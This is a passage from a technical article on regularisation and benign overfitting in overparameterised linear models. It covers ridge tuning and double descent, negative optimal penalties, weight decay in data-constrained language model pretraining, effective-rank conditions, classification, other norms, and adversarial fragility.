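Near the peak, the ridge penalty cuts the risk by a factor of five. It cuts the risk by 11 per cent at g = 2 and by less than half of one per cent at g = 10. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue explains the difference. At g = 1.1 it is about 0.002, so an unpenalised fit greatly amplifies noise in the weakest directions, and a small λ prevents this. At g = 10 it is about 4.7, so there is little amplification to prevent.

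These numbers only partly support the view that regularisation becomes redundant in high dimensions. The gain from a penalty does vanish, but at g = 10 neither method is much better than always predicting zero. The penalty adds little because the interpolator has already shrunk almost everything, including the signal. The conclusion also applies only to standard risk. Donhauser and colleagues find that under adversarial attack the gain persists at large d/n.

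In practice σ² and the length of θ* are unknown, so the formula for the best λ can't be used directly. Leave-one-out cross-validation can choose λ instead. It predicts each training label from a model fitted to the other n − 1 examples, and picks the λ with the smallest average squared error. Hastie and colleagues show that in this setting, when the true weights have no preferred direction, the risk of the chosen model approaches that of the best λ as n and d grow.

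### When extra features carry extra information

The model so far holds the total signal fixed and spreads it over more features as d grows, so a larger d only makes the problem harder. But people usually add features because the existing ones miss something.

Hastie and colleagues therefore also study labels that depend on features the model does not have. The missing signal acts partly as extra noise, and adding features reduces it. Suppose the model has d features, g per training example, and misses a share 1/(1 + g) of the signal, with σ² = 0.2 as before. With fewer features than examples, the interpolator's formula gives ordinary least squares, whose risk is never below 1, the risk of always predicting zero. The lowest risk, about 0.925, comes at g ≈ 5.3, deep in the overparameterised range. Someone who compared only unpenalised models would conclude that the largest models are best.

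The opposite advice applies with a tuned ridge penalty. In the same problem, the ridge model's risk is lowest near g = 1.4, close to where the interpolator's risk is highest. It is about 0.832 there and rises to 0.893 by g = 5.3. The penalty controls the variance directly, so the model does not need thousands of surplus features for that. At both sizes, ridge has a lower risk than the best interpolator of any size.

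Overparameterisation helps much more when the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Hastie and colleagues analyse a case where the label depends on a few hidden variables, and every observed feature is a random combination of them plus independent noise. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the interpolator's risk falls steadily beyond g = 1 and is lowest as g goes to infinity. At large g, the best explicit penalty tends to zero, even with noisy labels.

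### Tuning removes the double-descent peak

In the table, the tuned ridge risk rises smoothly with g and has no peak near 1. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for every finite n and d. If the features are independent Gaussians with equal variances, an extra training example never increases the expected risk of ridge regression with the best λ.

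Without a penalty, adding data can increase the risk. In an illustration with 500 features and σ² = 0.25, going from 250 examples to 450 raises the interpolator's risk from 0.75 to 2.35 by the large-sample formulas, because d/n falls from 2 to 1.11. With the best penalty, the same 200 extra examples lower the risk from 0.64 to 0.43.

The proof rests on the fact that the best λ is σ²d/n. In the ridge solution λ appears only multiplied by n, and nλ = σ²d does not change as data arrive. At this penalty, the risk is the expected sum over all d directions of

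$$\frac{\sigma^2}{ns+\sigma^2d}.$$

Here ns is the total squared component of the training inputs along a direction. When these totals are ranked by size, adding an example can increase the total at a given rank but cannot reduce it, so every term in the sum stays the same or falls. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the result also holds for any fixed nλ larger than the best one, so more data still helps a user who sets the penalty too high.

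They also prove that, under optimal tuning, a larger model is never worse if it is enlarged in a particular way. The labels depend on a large set of independent features, the model sees d random combinations of them, and each new combination is as informative as the last. In the example with missing signal, later features are less informative than earlier ones, and the tuned risk rises again after g = 1.4. Tuning removes the peak in both cases but does not guarantee that adding features helps.

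Beyond equal variances, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and input-dependent noise, in which some extra data is harmful even with the best ridge penalty. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the result holds for correlated Gaussian features. According to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), Patil and Du have since proved that optimally tuned ridge also avoids double descent for correlated features in the limit of large n and d. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that tuned penalties removed or reduced the peak in experiments with random features and convolutional networks, where no theorem applies.

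### When the best penalty is zero or negative

When inputs have equal variance in every direction, the best ridge penalty λ is never negative. Real inputs usually have a few directions with large variance and many with small variance, and the small-variance directions can have the same effect as a ridge penalty.

To see how, split each input into a strong part $z_i$, which determines the label, and a weak part $u_i$, made of very many irrelevant features whose variances add up to W. The ridge estimate has the form $\sum_i a_ix_i$, where the coefficients satisfy

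$$\sum_{j=1}^n\langle x_i,x_j\rangle a_j+n\lambda a_i=y_i\qquad\text{for every }i.$$

The inner product $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ equals $\langle z_i,z_j\rangle+\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$. For two different examples the weak term is close to zero, because many small products of random sign cancel. For an example paired with itself it is close to W. The equations therefore become

$$\sum_{j=1}^n\langle z_i,z_j\rangle a_j+(W+n\lambda)a_i\approx y_i ,$$

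which are the equations for ridge regression on the strong features alone, with penalty λ + W/n. Even at λ = 0, where the model fits every training label exactly, the weights on the strong features are those of a penalised fit. The weak features absorb the rest of each label. They hardly affect new predictions, provided they are numerous enough, a condition that effective rank makes precise.

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a general approximation in which the best explicit penalty is the usual penalty minus the built-in one. For example, with 100 training examples, ten strong features of variance 1, a true vector of length 1 and σ² = 0.2, the best penalty for the strong features alone would be 0.2 × 10/100 = 0.02. If the variances of the weak features add up to 1, the built-in penalty is 0.01, so the best explicit penalty is also 0.01. If they add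 up to 2, the best explicit penalty is zero. If they add up to 10, the built-in penalty is 0.1 and the best explicit penalty is −0.08.

A negative λ lengthens the weight vector. In the earlier problem with the single example x = (2, 1) and y = 5, setting λ = −1 gives the weights (2.5, 1.25), which output 6.25 and overshoot the training label. A negative λ helps only if the interpolator has shrunk the useful weights too far. The magnitude of λ must also stay below the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, or the formula fails.

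Hastie and colleagues trace the idea that noisy inputs act as a ridge back to Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995. Kobak and colleagues revived it in 2020 after finding real data sets on which the best penalty was negative. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, then worked out when this happens, by treating the effects of λ on variance and bias separately. Raising λ always lowers the variance. What it does to the bias depends on where the signal lies:

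- If the true weights tend to be larger in directions of high variance, raising λ from zero increases the bias. With little enough noise, the best penalty is negative.
- If the true weights tend to be larger in directions of low variance, raising λ from zero reduces the bias. The best penalty is then positive even when the labels contain no noise.
- If the size of the true weights has no relation to the variance, the best penalty is proportional to σ², so it is positive with noise and zero without.

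Wu and Xu also prove that the best penalty is never negative when d is smaller than n, which supports the view that a negative λ cancels shrinkage caused by overparameterisation. Enough noise makes the best penalty positive again, but the amount needed rises with d/n. Suppose a quarter of the directions have five times the variance of the rest, and the average squared true weight in them is also five times as large. Their bound then guarantees a negative best penalty for noise variance up to about 1 per cent of the signal's variance at g = 2, and about 16 per cent at g = 8. According to Wu and Xu, Tsigler and Bartlett's *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) constructs inputs with a few dominant directions for which a negative penalty gives a better guarantee than interpolation.

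Regularisation can still help when the best ridge penalty is negative. Ridge penalises weight equally in every direction, including those where the true weights are large. Wu and Xu also consider penalties that vary by direction, and find that the best one penalises each direction in inverse proportion to its average squared true weight. With this weighting, the best λ is again proportional to σ², so it is positive whenever there is noise, and the risk is at least as low as that of the best ordinary ridge, even when negative values of λ are allowed. However, the best weighting depends on the unknown signal. A user restricted to ordinary ridge should include zero and, where the formula allows, negative values in the search for λ.

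### Weight decay in large language models

Recent experiments suggest that even language models, the largest models in use, still need explicit regularisation when training data are scarce. For *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text, repeating the text for several epochs. They chose this setting because the computing power used for training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent.

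Kim and colleagues found that, with the customary weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss on held-out text than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each size. When they also tuned weight decay, the loss fell with every increase in size.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
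| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay value reaches about 30 times the customary one and rises with the number of parameters, as λ = σ²g does for linear regression. Kim and colleagues connect the steady improvement to the theory of optimally tuned ridge. The match is only qualitative, because their optimiser, AdamW, shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so its weight decay values are not on the same scale as λ.

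Kim and colleagues' experiments with ensembles also fit the variance account. An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained models, which reduces variance without any penalty. For very large ensembles, they estimated that the best members use less weight decay and more epochs than the best single model. Retuning the members accordingly lowered the predicted limiting loss from 3.34 to 3.27. They offer a different explanation, that more heavily fitted members may learn different features of the data, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

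Two papers find that explicit regularisation helps when training data is repeated. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares weight decay of 1.0 with the standard 0.1 across a grid of model sizes and data budgets. The stronger setting cut the fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70 per cent, and the best value increased as data became scarcer or computing power more plentiful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that randomly masking parts of the text during training helps even when weight decay is already strong.

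By contrast, in single-epoch training, where a model sees each piece of text only once, the weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every computing budget. A model that never returns to an example has less opportunity to memorise its noise, so a strong penalty has less variance to remove. The comparison did not include a weight decay of zero, so it does not show that zero would be better than 0.1.

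## How a model can fit noise and still predict well

When inputs have many weak, irrelevant features, a model can fit every noisy label exactly and still treat the strong features as ridge regression would. This overfitting is benign if the model's standard risk approaches that of the best linear predictor θ\* as the training set grows. Overfitting cannot be benign when all features have equal variance and there is a signal to learn, because a d/n large enough to remove the fitted model's variance also removes almost all of the signal. Benign overfitting needs a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones that absorb the noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out how few strong directions and how many weak ones it needs.

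### Two effective ranks

Let $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, from strongest to weakest. Set aside the k strongest directions. Bartlett and colleagues count the rest in two ways, each of which gives less weight to weaker directions:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{j>k}v_j}{v_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{j>k}v_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j>k}v_j^2}.$$

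If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both effective ranks equal m. If one direction dominates, both are close to 1. In between, $R_k$ is at least $r_k$ and at most $r_k^2$. With one direction of variance 1 and 9,999 of variance 0.01, $r_0$ is about 101 and $R_0$ about 5,100, so a single large direction reduces $r_k$ much more than $R_k$.

The critical index k\* separates strong directions from weak ones. It is the smallest k for which $r_k\ge bn$, where b is a constant above 1 that depends only on how heavy the tails of the inputs are. So k\* is the number of strong directions that must be set aside before the remaining variance is spread thinly enough relative to n.

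The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components, and that neither these components nor the label noise have heavy tails. If k\* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the minimum-norm interpolator's expected excess risk, meaning its standard risk above that of θ\*, is at least a constant fraction of σ². Otherwise, the part of the excess risk due to noise is, up to constant factors,

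$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big).$$

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound of this form, so overfitting is benign only if both ratios are small. The upper bound also contains a bias term for the shrunken signal. When $r_0$ is below $n$, this term is at most of order $\|\theta^*\|_2^2\,v_1\sqrt{r_0/n}$, apart from a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bartlett and colleagues therefore call a sequence of problems benign if $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all tend to zero.

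### Where the noise goes

The term σ²k\*/n is the usual variance of least squares. The model estimates k\* strong weights from n noisy labels, and each estimate adds about σ²/n to the risk.

The other term comes from memorising the noise that the strong weights cannot fit. As before, $u_i$ is the weak part of training input i, and its squared length is close to the total weak variance W. The inner product of two different weak parts has typical size $\sqrt{\sum_{j>k^*}v_j^2}$. Dividing by W gives the typical cosine of the angle between them, $1/\sqrt{R_{k^*}}$. When the effective rank $R_{k^*}$ is one million, this cosine is about 0.001, so the weak parts are nearly orthogonal.

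The model can therefore store each label's noise $\varepsilon_i$ separately, by adding the vector

$$\frac1W\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_iu_i$$

to its weights. On training input i this vector outputs about $\varepsilon_i$, because $\langle u_i,u_i\rangle/W$ is close to 1 and the other terms nearly cancel. A new input with weak part u is nearly orthogonal to every stored $u_i$. The output there is a sum of n small terms of random sign, with variance

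$$\frac{n\sigma^2\sum_{j>k^*}v_j^2}{W^2}=\frac{\sigma^2n}{R_{k^*}} .$$

The same vector thus reproduces the noise in full on the training inputs and contributes almost nothing elsewhere.

The condition $r_{k^*}\ge bn$ ensures that no weak direction has too large a share of W. Along direction k\* + 1, the n training inputs have a total squared component of about $nv_{k^*+1}$. If that were comparable to W, the inputs would overlap noticeably in that direction, fitting the noise in one label would disturb the fit to the others, and the direction would have to count as strong. Bartlett and colleagues show that once the condition holds, the n × n matrix of inner products $\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$ has all its eigenvalues within constant factors of W. The matrix therefore acts like W times the identity, which is the built-in ridge penalty of W/n.

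### A worked example

Take n = 1,000 training examples, ten directions of variance 1, one million directions of variance 0.0001, and noise variance σ² = 0.25. The weak directions have total variance W = 100, so the built-in ridge penalty is 100/1,000 = 0.1.

With no directions set aside, $r_0=110/1=110$, which is less than n. Setting aside up to nine strong directions barely changes this value. With all ten set aside, $r_{10}=100/0.0001=1{,}000{,}000$, a thousand times n, so k\* = 10 unless the unspecified constant b is very large. The weak directions have equal variance, so $R_{10}$ is also one million. The ten strong directions add 0.25 × 10/1,000 = 0.0025 to the risk, and the memorised noise adds 0.25 × 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.00025. The model fits a thousand noisy labels exactly, yet the memorised noise raises its squared error on new noisy labels by only 0.1 per cent.

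The ridge penalty also shrinks the signal. Suppose θ\* has length 1 and lies in the strong directions. With a penalty of 0.1, the model recovers 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of each strong weight. The squared bias is about (0.1/1.1)² = 0.008, three times the total error due to noise.

A large-sample approximation from random matrix theory, the method Hastie and colleagues used, gives the total without unknown constants. Let κ be the positive number for which the fractions $p_j=v_j/(v_j+\kappa)$ add up to n. The interpolator recovers a fraction $p_j$ of the signal in direction j, so κ is the built-in ridge. Then

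$$\text{squared error on new noisy labels}\approx\frac{\sigma^2+\text{squared bias}}{1-h},\qquad h=\frac1n\sum_jp_j^2 .$$

A strong direction has $p_j$ near 1 and adds 1/n to h. A weak one has $p_j$ near $nv_j/W$, and the weak directions together add $n/R_{k^*}$. So h is approximately k\*/n + n/$R_{k^*}$, the same quantity as in the theorem. For equal variances, h = n/d = 1/g, which recovers the earlier variance formula σ²/(g − 1).

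The table keeps the ten strong directions, n and σ² fixed and changes only the weak directions. The last column excludes the unavoidable 0.25.

| Number of weak directions | Variance of each | Total W | Squared bias | h | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
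| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Interpolation fails in two ways here. With a million weak directions of variance 0.001, it memorises the noise harmlessly but shrinks each strong weight by half. With 2,000 weak directions, it keeps nearly all of the signal but has too few directions to spread the noise across, so the noise doubles the squared error on new labels. The error added by memorised noise depends on the number of equal weak directions and hardly at all on their variance. The variance matters a great deal, however, once an adversary chooses the inputs.

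Losing the signal can make predictions worse even when the labels contain no noise. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study one informative direction of variance γ among d nuisance directions of variance 1, with n training examples whose nuisance parts are exactly orthogonal. The interpolator recovers a fraction nγ/(nγ + d) of the signal, so it needs many more than d/γ examples to recover most of it. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 500, it recovers half, and its test error is 0.2525, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

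The best combination of the same training inputs reaches that error with about 15 examples, but only by predicting values well above the training labels. A negative ridge penalty has the same effect. Between about d/γ² and d/γ examples, every combination of the training inputs that predicts well has a larger training error than the model that always outputs zero.

### Which inputs qualify

Overfitting can be divided into three categories according to the limit of h as n grows. If h tends to 0 and the bias also vanishes, overfitting is benign. If h tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, the noise multiplies the best possible error by a fixed factor, and overfitting is tempered. If h tends to 1, the error grows without limit, and overfitting is catastrophic. According to Ranade and Sahai, Mallinar and colleagues introduced these categories in 2022.

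Ranade and Sahai's standard example of the tempered kind is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. It fits every training label, and with enough data its error rate approaches roughly twice the best possible. The rate is about double because noise in either the copied label or the test label can cause an error, and both are equally noisy.

For linear regression with a fixed covariance matrix and infinitely many directions, the category depends on how fast the variances $v_k$ decay:

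- If $v_k=k^{-\alpha}$ with α above 1, the variance remaining after k directions is about $k^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, so $r_k$ is about k/(α − 1). It reaches bn only when k is proportional to n, so k\*/n does not vanish. The large-sample approximation gives h = 1 − 1/α, which makes the limiting squared error α times σ². Overfitting is tempered, and at α = 2 the error doubles, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.
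- If $v_k=e^{-k}$, then $r_k$ is about 1.6 for every k and never reaches bn. The same approximation gives an h close to 1 − 1/n and a squared error of about nσ², so overfitting is catastrophic.
- If α is 1 or less and nothing else speeds up the decay, the variances have an infinite sum, and the inputs would have infinite length.

Benign overfitting requires the variances to decay only just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Bartlett and colleagues prove that variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$ allow it exactly when α = 1 and β > 1. For these variances, $r_k$ grows like k ln k, so k\* is of order n/ln n. Both noise terms then shrink slowly, like 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves them.

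A large but finite number of directions is far less restrictive. Suppose the variances decay exponentially, and a small constant $\epsilon_n$ is then added to each of the first $d_n$, with none beyond. This describes data with a few important directions plus faint noise in every feature. Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign exactly when three things hold as n grows:

- $d_n/n$ tends to infinity, which leaves room for the noise.
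- The total faint variance $W=\epsilon_nd_n$ grows more slowly than n, so the built-in ridge W/n fades and the signal survives.
- W is not exponentially small in n. About ln(n/W) of the decaying directions, up to a constant, stand out enough to count as strong, and that number has to remain small compared with n.

The worked example has this shape, which Bartlett and colleagues regard as the generic case. They regard the infinite-dimensional case as unusual. Their proof requires inputs built from independent components with light tails. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition in terms of effective rank that also covers heavy-tailed inputs, provided the inputs are not too often close to zero in any direction.

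### Classification

The usual model for classification has two clouds of inputs, centred at μ and −μ. An example with true label y has input yμ + z, where z is random. In the simplest case z has d independent features of variance 1, so its length is close to √d. A fraction f of the training labels may be flipped. The results concern the max-margin classifier, the limiting direction of gradient descent on the logistic loss.

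When d is large enough, the random parts $z_i$ are nearly orthogonal, so the random part of one training example adds little to the margin of another. Every example is then a support vector, and the max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) proves this for inputs of unequal variance too, provided the total variance is large enough.

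A calculation that treats the random parts as exactly orthogonal to each other and to μ shows what the classifier does. Require a margin of 1 on every training label, and let m be the output that μ alone contributes. A correctly labelled example needs a further 1 − m from its own random part. A flipped example starts at −m, so it needs 1 + m. Producing an output a through $z_i$ costs a²/d in squared length, and producing m through μ costs m²/‖μ‖². The classifier minimises the total:

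$$\|\theta\|_2^2=\frac{m^2}{\|\mu\|_2^2}+\frac nd\Big[(1-f)(1-m)^2+f(1+m)^2\Big].$$

A new example has margin m plus a random term with standard deviation $\|\theta\|_2$, so the error rate depends on $m/\|\theta\|_2$. Without flipped labels the best m gives

$$\frac{m^2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}=\frac{n\|\mu\|_2^4}{n\|\mu\|_2^2+d}.$$

Cao and colleagues prove that, when d is at least of order n² and large compared with $n\sqrt{\ln n}\,\|\mu\|_2$, the error rate is at most $e^{-cx}$, where x is this number and c is a positive constant. For Gaussian inputs, they prove matching lower bounds when one term of the denominator dominates the other. The error rate therefore tends to zero if $\|\mu\|_2$ tends to infinity and grows faster than $(d/n)^{1/4}$.

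Suppose n = 100 and d = 40,000, so $(d/n)^{1/4}$ is about 4.5. The random part of each input has length about 200. For Gaussian features, the formulas give these error rates on true test labels:

| Length of μ | No flipped training labels (%) | 10 per cent flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |

When μ has length 10, the classifier has memorised ten wrong labels out of a hundred, yet it misclassifies only about three new examples in 10,000. Although the centres are only 20 apart, the error rate depends on the spread along the classifier's own direction, which has standard deviation 1. When μ has length 5, the overfitting is far from benign, because the classifier makes many more errors than one that knew μ, which would hardly ever err.

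Cao and colleagues improved on Chatterji and Long's 2021 result for inputs of nearly equal variance. The exponent in the earlier bound is of order ‖μ‖⁴/d, without the factor n. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 10, ignoring constants, the earlier exponent is 0.25 rather than 20, and 0.25 is too small to guarantee a low error. However, Chatterji and Long allowed flipped labels, while the only noise in Cao and colleagues' model is the overlap between the two clouds.

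Cao and colleagues also show how unequal variances help. If the variances are $k^{-\alpha}$ with α between 1/2 and 1, their sum grows with d, which keeps the examples nearly orthogonal. The sum of their squares remains bounded, so the memorised part barely affects predictions on new examples. With these variances and a fixed number of examples, the length of μ needed for a small error does not depend on d, whereas with equal variances it grows like $d^{1/4}$.

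### How general the classification result is

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) extended the analysis of flipped labels to a much broader class of input distributions and to signals of any strength above a threshold. Earlier proofs assumed light-tailed inputs of roughly equal length, but this paper's proof requires only that the inputs be nearly orthogonal, which holds when d is large enough and each feature has slightly more than two finite moments.

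The required dimension d depends on the tails of the feature distribution. If the features have equal variance and four finite moments, and the input scale does not fluctuate, d of order n³ suffices. For Gaussian features, d well above n² is enough. In that regime, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, with a fixed fraction of flipped labels, overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖ grows faster than $(d/n)^{1/4}$ and not benign if it grows at that rate or slower.

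They also found that flipped labels change the effect of a strong signal. With clean labels, moving the clouds further apart reduces the error without limit. With flipped labels the improvement stops once ‖μ‖² is well above d/n. The formula for $\|\theta\|_2^2$ explains why. A flipped example needs 1 + m from its own random part, so the stronger the contribution of μ, the more the model has to spend on overriding it. As ‖μ‖ grows, m approaches 1 − 2f, and

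$$\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{m^2}\to\frac nd\cdot\frac{4f(1-f)}{(1-2f)^2} .$$

This remainder does not depend on μ, and only a larger d/n reduces it. In the example with 10 per cent of labels flipped, the margin cannot exceed about 27 standard deviations however far apart the clouds are, though that is still ample. Hashimoto and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with the same dependence on f, n, d and ‖μ‖, so the plateau comes from the classifier rather than from their method of proof.

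### Other norms

Training methods other than plain gradient descent can favour interpolators that are small in a different norm. In some settings, Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, tends towards interpolators whose largest absolute weight is small. When only a few features matter, the usual choice is an interpolator with a small sum of absolute weights. Whether overfitting is benign depends on the norm and, for some norms, also on finer details of the data.

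Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, treat Gaussian inputs and an arbitrary norm. Let u again be the weak part of an input, and let $\|u\|_*$ be its dual norm, which is also the most that a weight vector of norm 1 can output on u. They prove two bounds, each up to a factor that tends to 1 under suitable conditions. Every interpolator of norm at most B, where B is at least the norm of θ\*, has squared error on new noisy labels of at most $(B\,\mathbb E\|u\|_*)^2/n$. And there is an interpolator whose norm is no more than $\|\theta^*\|+\sigma\sqrt n/\mathbb E\|u\|_*$. Together these give

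$$\text{squared error}\le\Big(\sigma+\frac{\|\theta^*\|\,\mathbb E\|u\|_*}{\sqrt n}\Big)^2 .$$

If the second term vanishes, the error approaches σ², the lowest possible value. The argument applies to every interpolator whose norm is close enough to the minimum, so training need not find the exact minimum. For finite samples, the bound can be loose. In the worked regression example, the bound is 0.67 even without the correction factors, while the large-sample approximation gives 0.26.

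The correction factors tend to 1 only if general versions of the effective ranks are large. The general version of R compares $\mathbb E\|u\|_*$ with how much the most efficient memorising vector disturbs new outputs. For the Euclidean norm, it is essentially the original $R_k$. For the sum of absolute weights, the most efficient vector uses only the feature that is largest on the input to be memorised. Among m Gaussian features of equal variance, the largest is only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero, so the effective rank is about 2 ln m. This rank has to be much larger than n, so Koehler and colleagues need a number of features exponential in n. For n = 1,000, m would have to be far above $10^{217}$.

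Barzilai and Shamir (2026) report in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that sharper results for Gaussian inputs weaken that requirement. With suitable variances, the excess risk falls like σ²/ln(d/n), so it vanishes as d/n grows, but very slowly. At d/n = 1,000 it is about 0.14σ², ignoring constants, compared with 0.001σ² from the noise memorised by the Euclidean interpolator.

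Barzilai and Shamir themselves drop the Gaussian assumption. They consider the $\ell_p$ norms, in which one adds the p-th powers of the absolute weights and takes the p-th root. For p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, for p = 1 the sum of absolute weights, and as p tends to infinity it becomes the largest absolute weight. The inputs have S strong features and m weak ones, all independent with light tails, and each weak feature has variance s². Let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. For any fixed p above 1, including infinity, overfitting is benign if S is small compared with n and, ignoring logarithms,

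$$s^2m^{2/q}S^{\max(2/p-1,\,0)}\ \ll\ n\ \ll\ m^{\min(2/q,\,1)} .$$

The left-hand condition limits how much the signal shrinks, and the right-hand one ensures that there are enough weak features to absorb the noise. For p = 2 they reduce to s²m ≪ n ≪ m, which matches the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. The right-hand condition becomes very demanding as p approaches 1. At p = 1.1, the number of weak features m must be well above $n^{5.5}$, which is about $3\times10^{16}$ for 1,000 examples.

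For the largest-weight norm, the left-hand condition becomes s²m² ≪ n. The worked example violates it badly, since s²m² is $10^8$ and n is 1,000. This norm depends only on the size of the largest weight, so the weak features can fit the labels with a million tiny weights while keeping the norm very small. By Barzilai and Shamir's approximation, the resulting interpolator has no weight larger than about 0.004. If the signal is spread equally over ten strong features, their true weights are 0.32 each, so the model recovers about 1 per cent of the signal. On the same data, the Euclidean interpolator recovers 91 per cent.

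The case p = 1 is an exception. Barzilai and Shamir construct inputs with more than $2n2^n$ features, each taking only two values, ±1 for one strong feature and ±s for the weak ones. The true weights are zero, so the labels are pure noise. For a suitable light-tailed noise distribution, with probability at least 1/5, the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights has an excess risk of at least σ² ln(n)/9, which grows with n. Overfitting is benign for Gaussian inputs with the same variances and a similarly large dimension.

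The difference comes from how large a norm the weak features need to fit the labels. For a given strong weight, the weak features must fit the remaining errors on the n training examples. With Gaussian features, the smallest norm that does this is proportional to the Euclidean length of the vector of errors. The model's strong weight is therefore close to the least-squares value, which averages over the noise. For p above 1, other light-tailed features behave in nearly the same way because of a central limit theorem.

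If features take two values and their number is exponential in n, every pattern of n signs occurs among the weak features. The total size of the weak weights needed to fit the errors is then proportional to the largest error. The model sets its strong weight to reduce the worst errors, so a few extreme labels determine that weight, and larger datasets contain more extreme labels.

The theorem requires about 42 million features for 20 examples and more than $10^{32}$ for 100, so it does not show what happens at practical sizes. Barzilai and Shamir also ran a small experiment with 75 examples and 2,000 features, all cosines of the same variable. The interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights predicted clearly worse than those that minimise the Euclidean norm or the largest absolute weight. The features depend on one another, which the theorems do not allow, so the experiment is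 evidence from one data set rather than a test of the theory.

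## Why fitted noise makes a model fragile under attack

In benign overfitting, the model fits label noise using many directions in which the inputs vary little, so large weights there hardly affect predictions on ordinary inputs. An adversary can shift an input along those directions, and the large weights then change the prediction. Under a Euclidean attack, the damage depends on the length of the parameter vector, and fitting noise can make that vector very long while adding almost nothing to standard risk. A ridge penalty or early stopping keeps the vector short.

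### The length of the parameter vector

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, add an adversary to the regression model of Bartlett and colleagues. The adversary may move a test input x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Hao and Zhang measure error against the true output on the original input, so the earlier formula for the worst squared error becomes

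$$\big(|\langle\theta-\theta^*,x\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2 .$$

Multiplying this out gives the ordinary squared error, the term $\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$, and a cross term that lies between zero and the sum of the other two. Averaging over test inputs therefore gives

$$R(\theta)+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2\ \le\ R_\epsilon(\theta)\ \le\ 2\big(R(\theta)+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2\big),$$

where both risks leave out the noise in the test label. Once standard risk is low, robustness depends almost entirely on the length of θ. Even the true vector θ\* has a robust risk of $\epsilon^2\|\theta^*\|_2^2$, because the attack changes its output too.

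The vector that memorises the noise is $\frac1W\sum_i\varepsilon_iu_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in label i, $u_i$ the weak part of its input and W the total weak variance. Because the $u_i$ are nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths close to W, the squared length of this vector is about

$$\frac{1}{W^2}\cdot n\sigma^2\cdot W=\frac{n\sigma^2}{W}=\frac{\sigma^2}{W/n}.$$

The denominator W/n is the built-in ridge penalty. For a fixed signal, benign overfitting requires this penalty to tend to zero as n grows. If the noise variance stays constant, the squared length of the fitted noise then tends to infinity.

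Hao and Zhang prove that in this regime, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero while its robust risk diverges, for any fixed attack radius. This holds even if the noise shrinks as n grows, as long as σ² remains much larger than W/n. Without noise, this mechanism disappears because the interpolator is a projection of θ\* and cannot have a larger norm. However, Donhauser and colleagues found that a penalty can still reduce robust risk in that case.

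### The worked example under attack

The earlier example had 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions of variance 1, one million weak directions of variance 0.0001 and noise variance 0.25. The true vector had length 1 and lay in the strong directions. The variances of the weak directions sum to W = 100, so the fitted noise has a squared length of about 1,000 × 0.25/100 = 2.5, more than twice that of the true vector.

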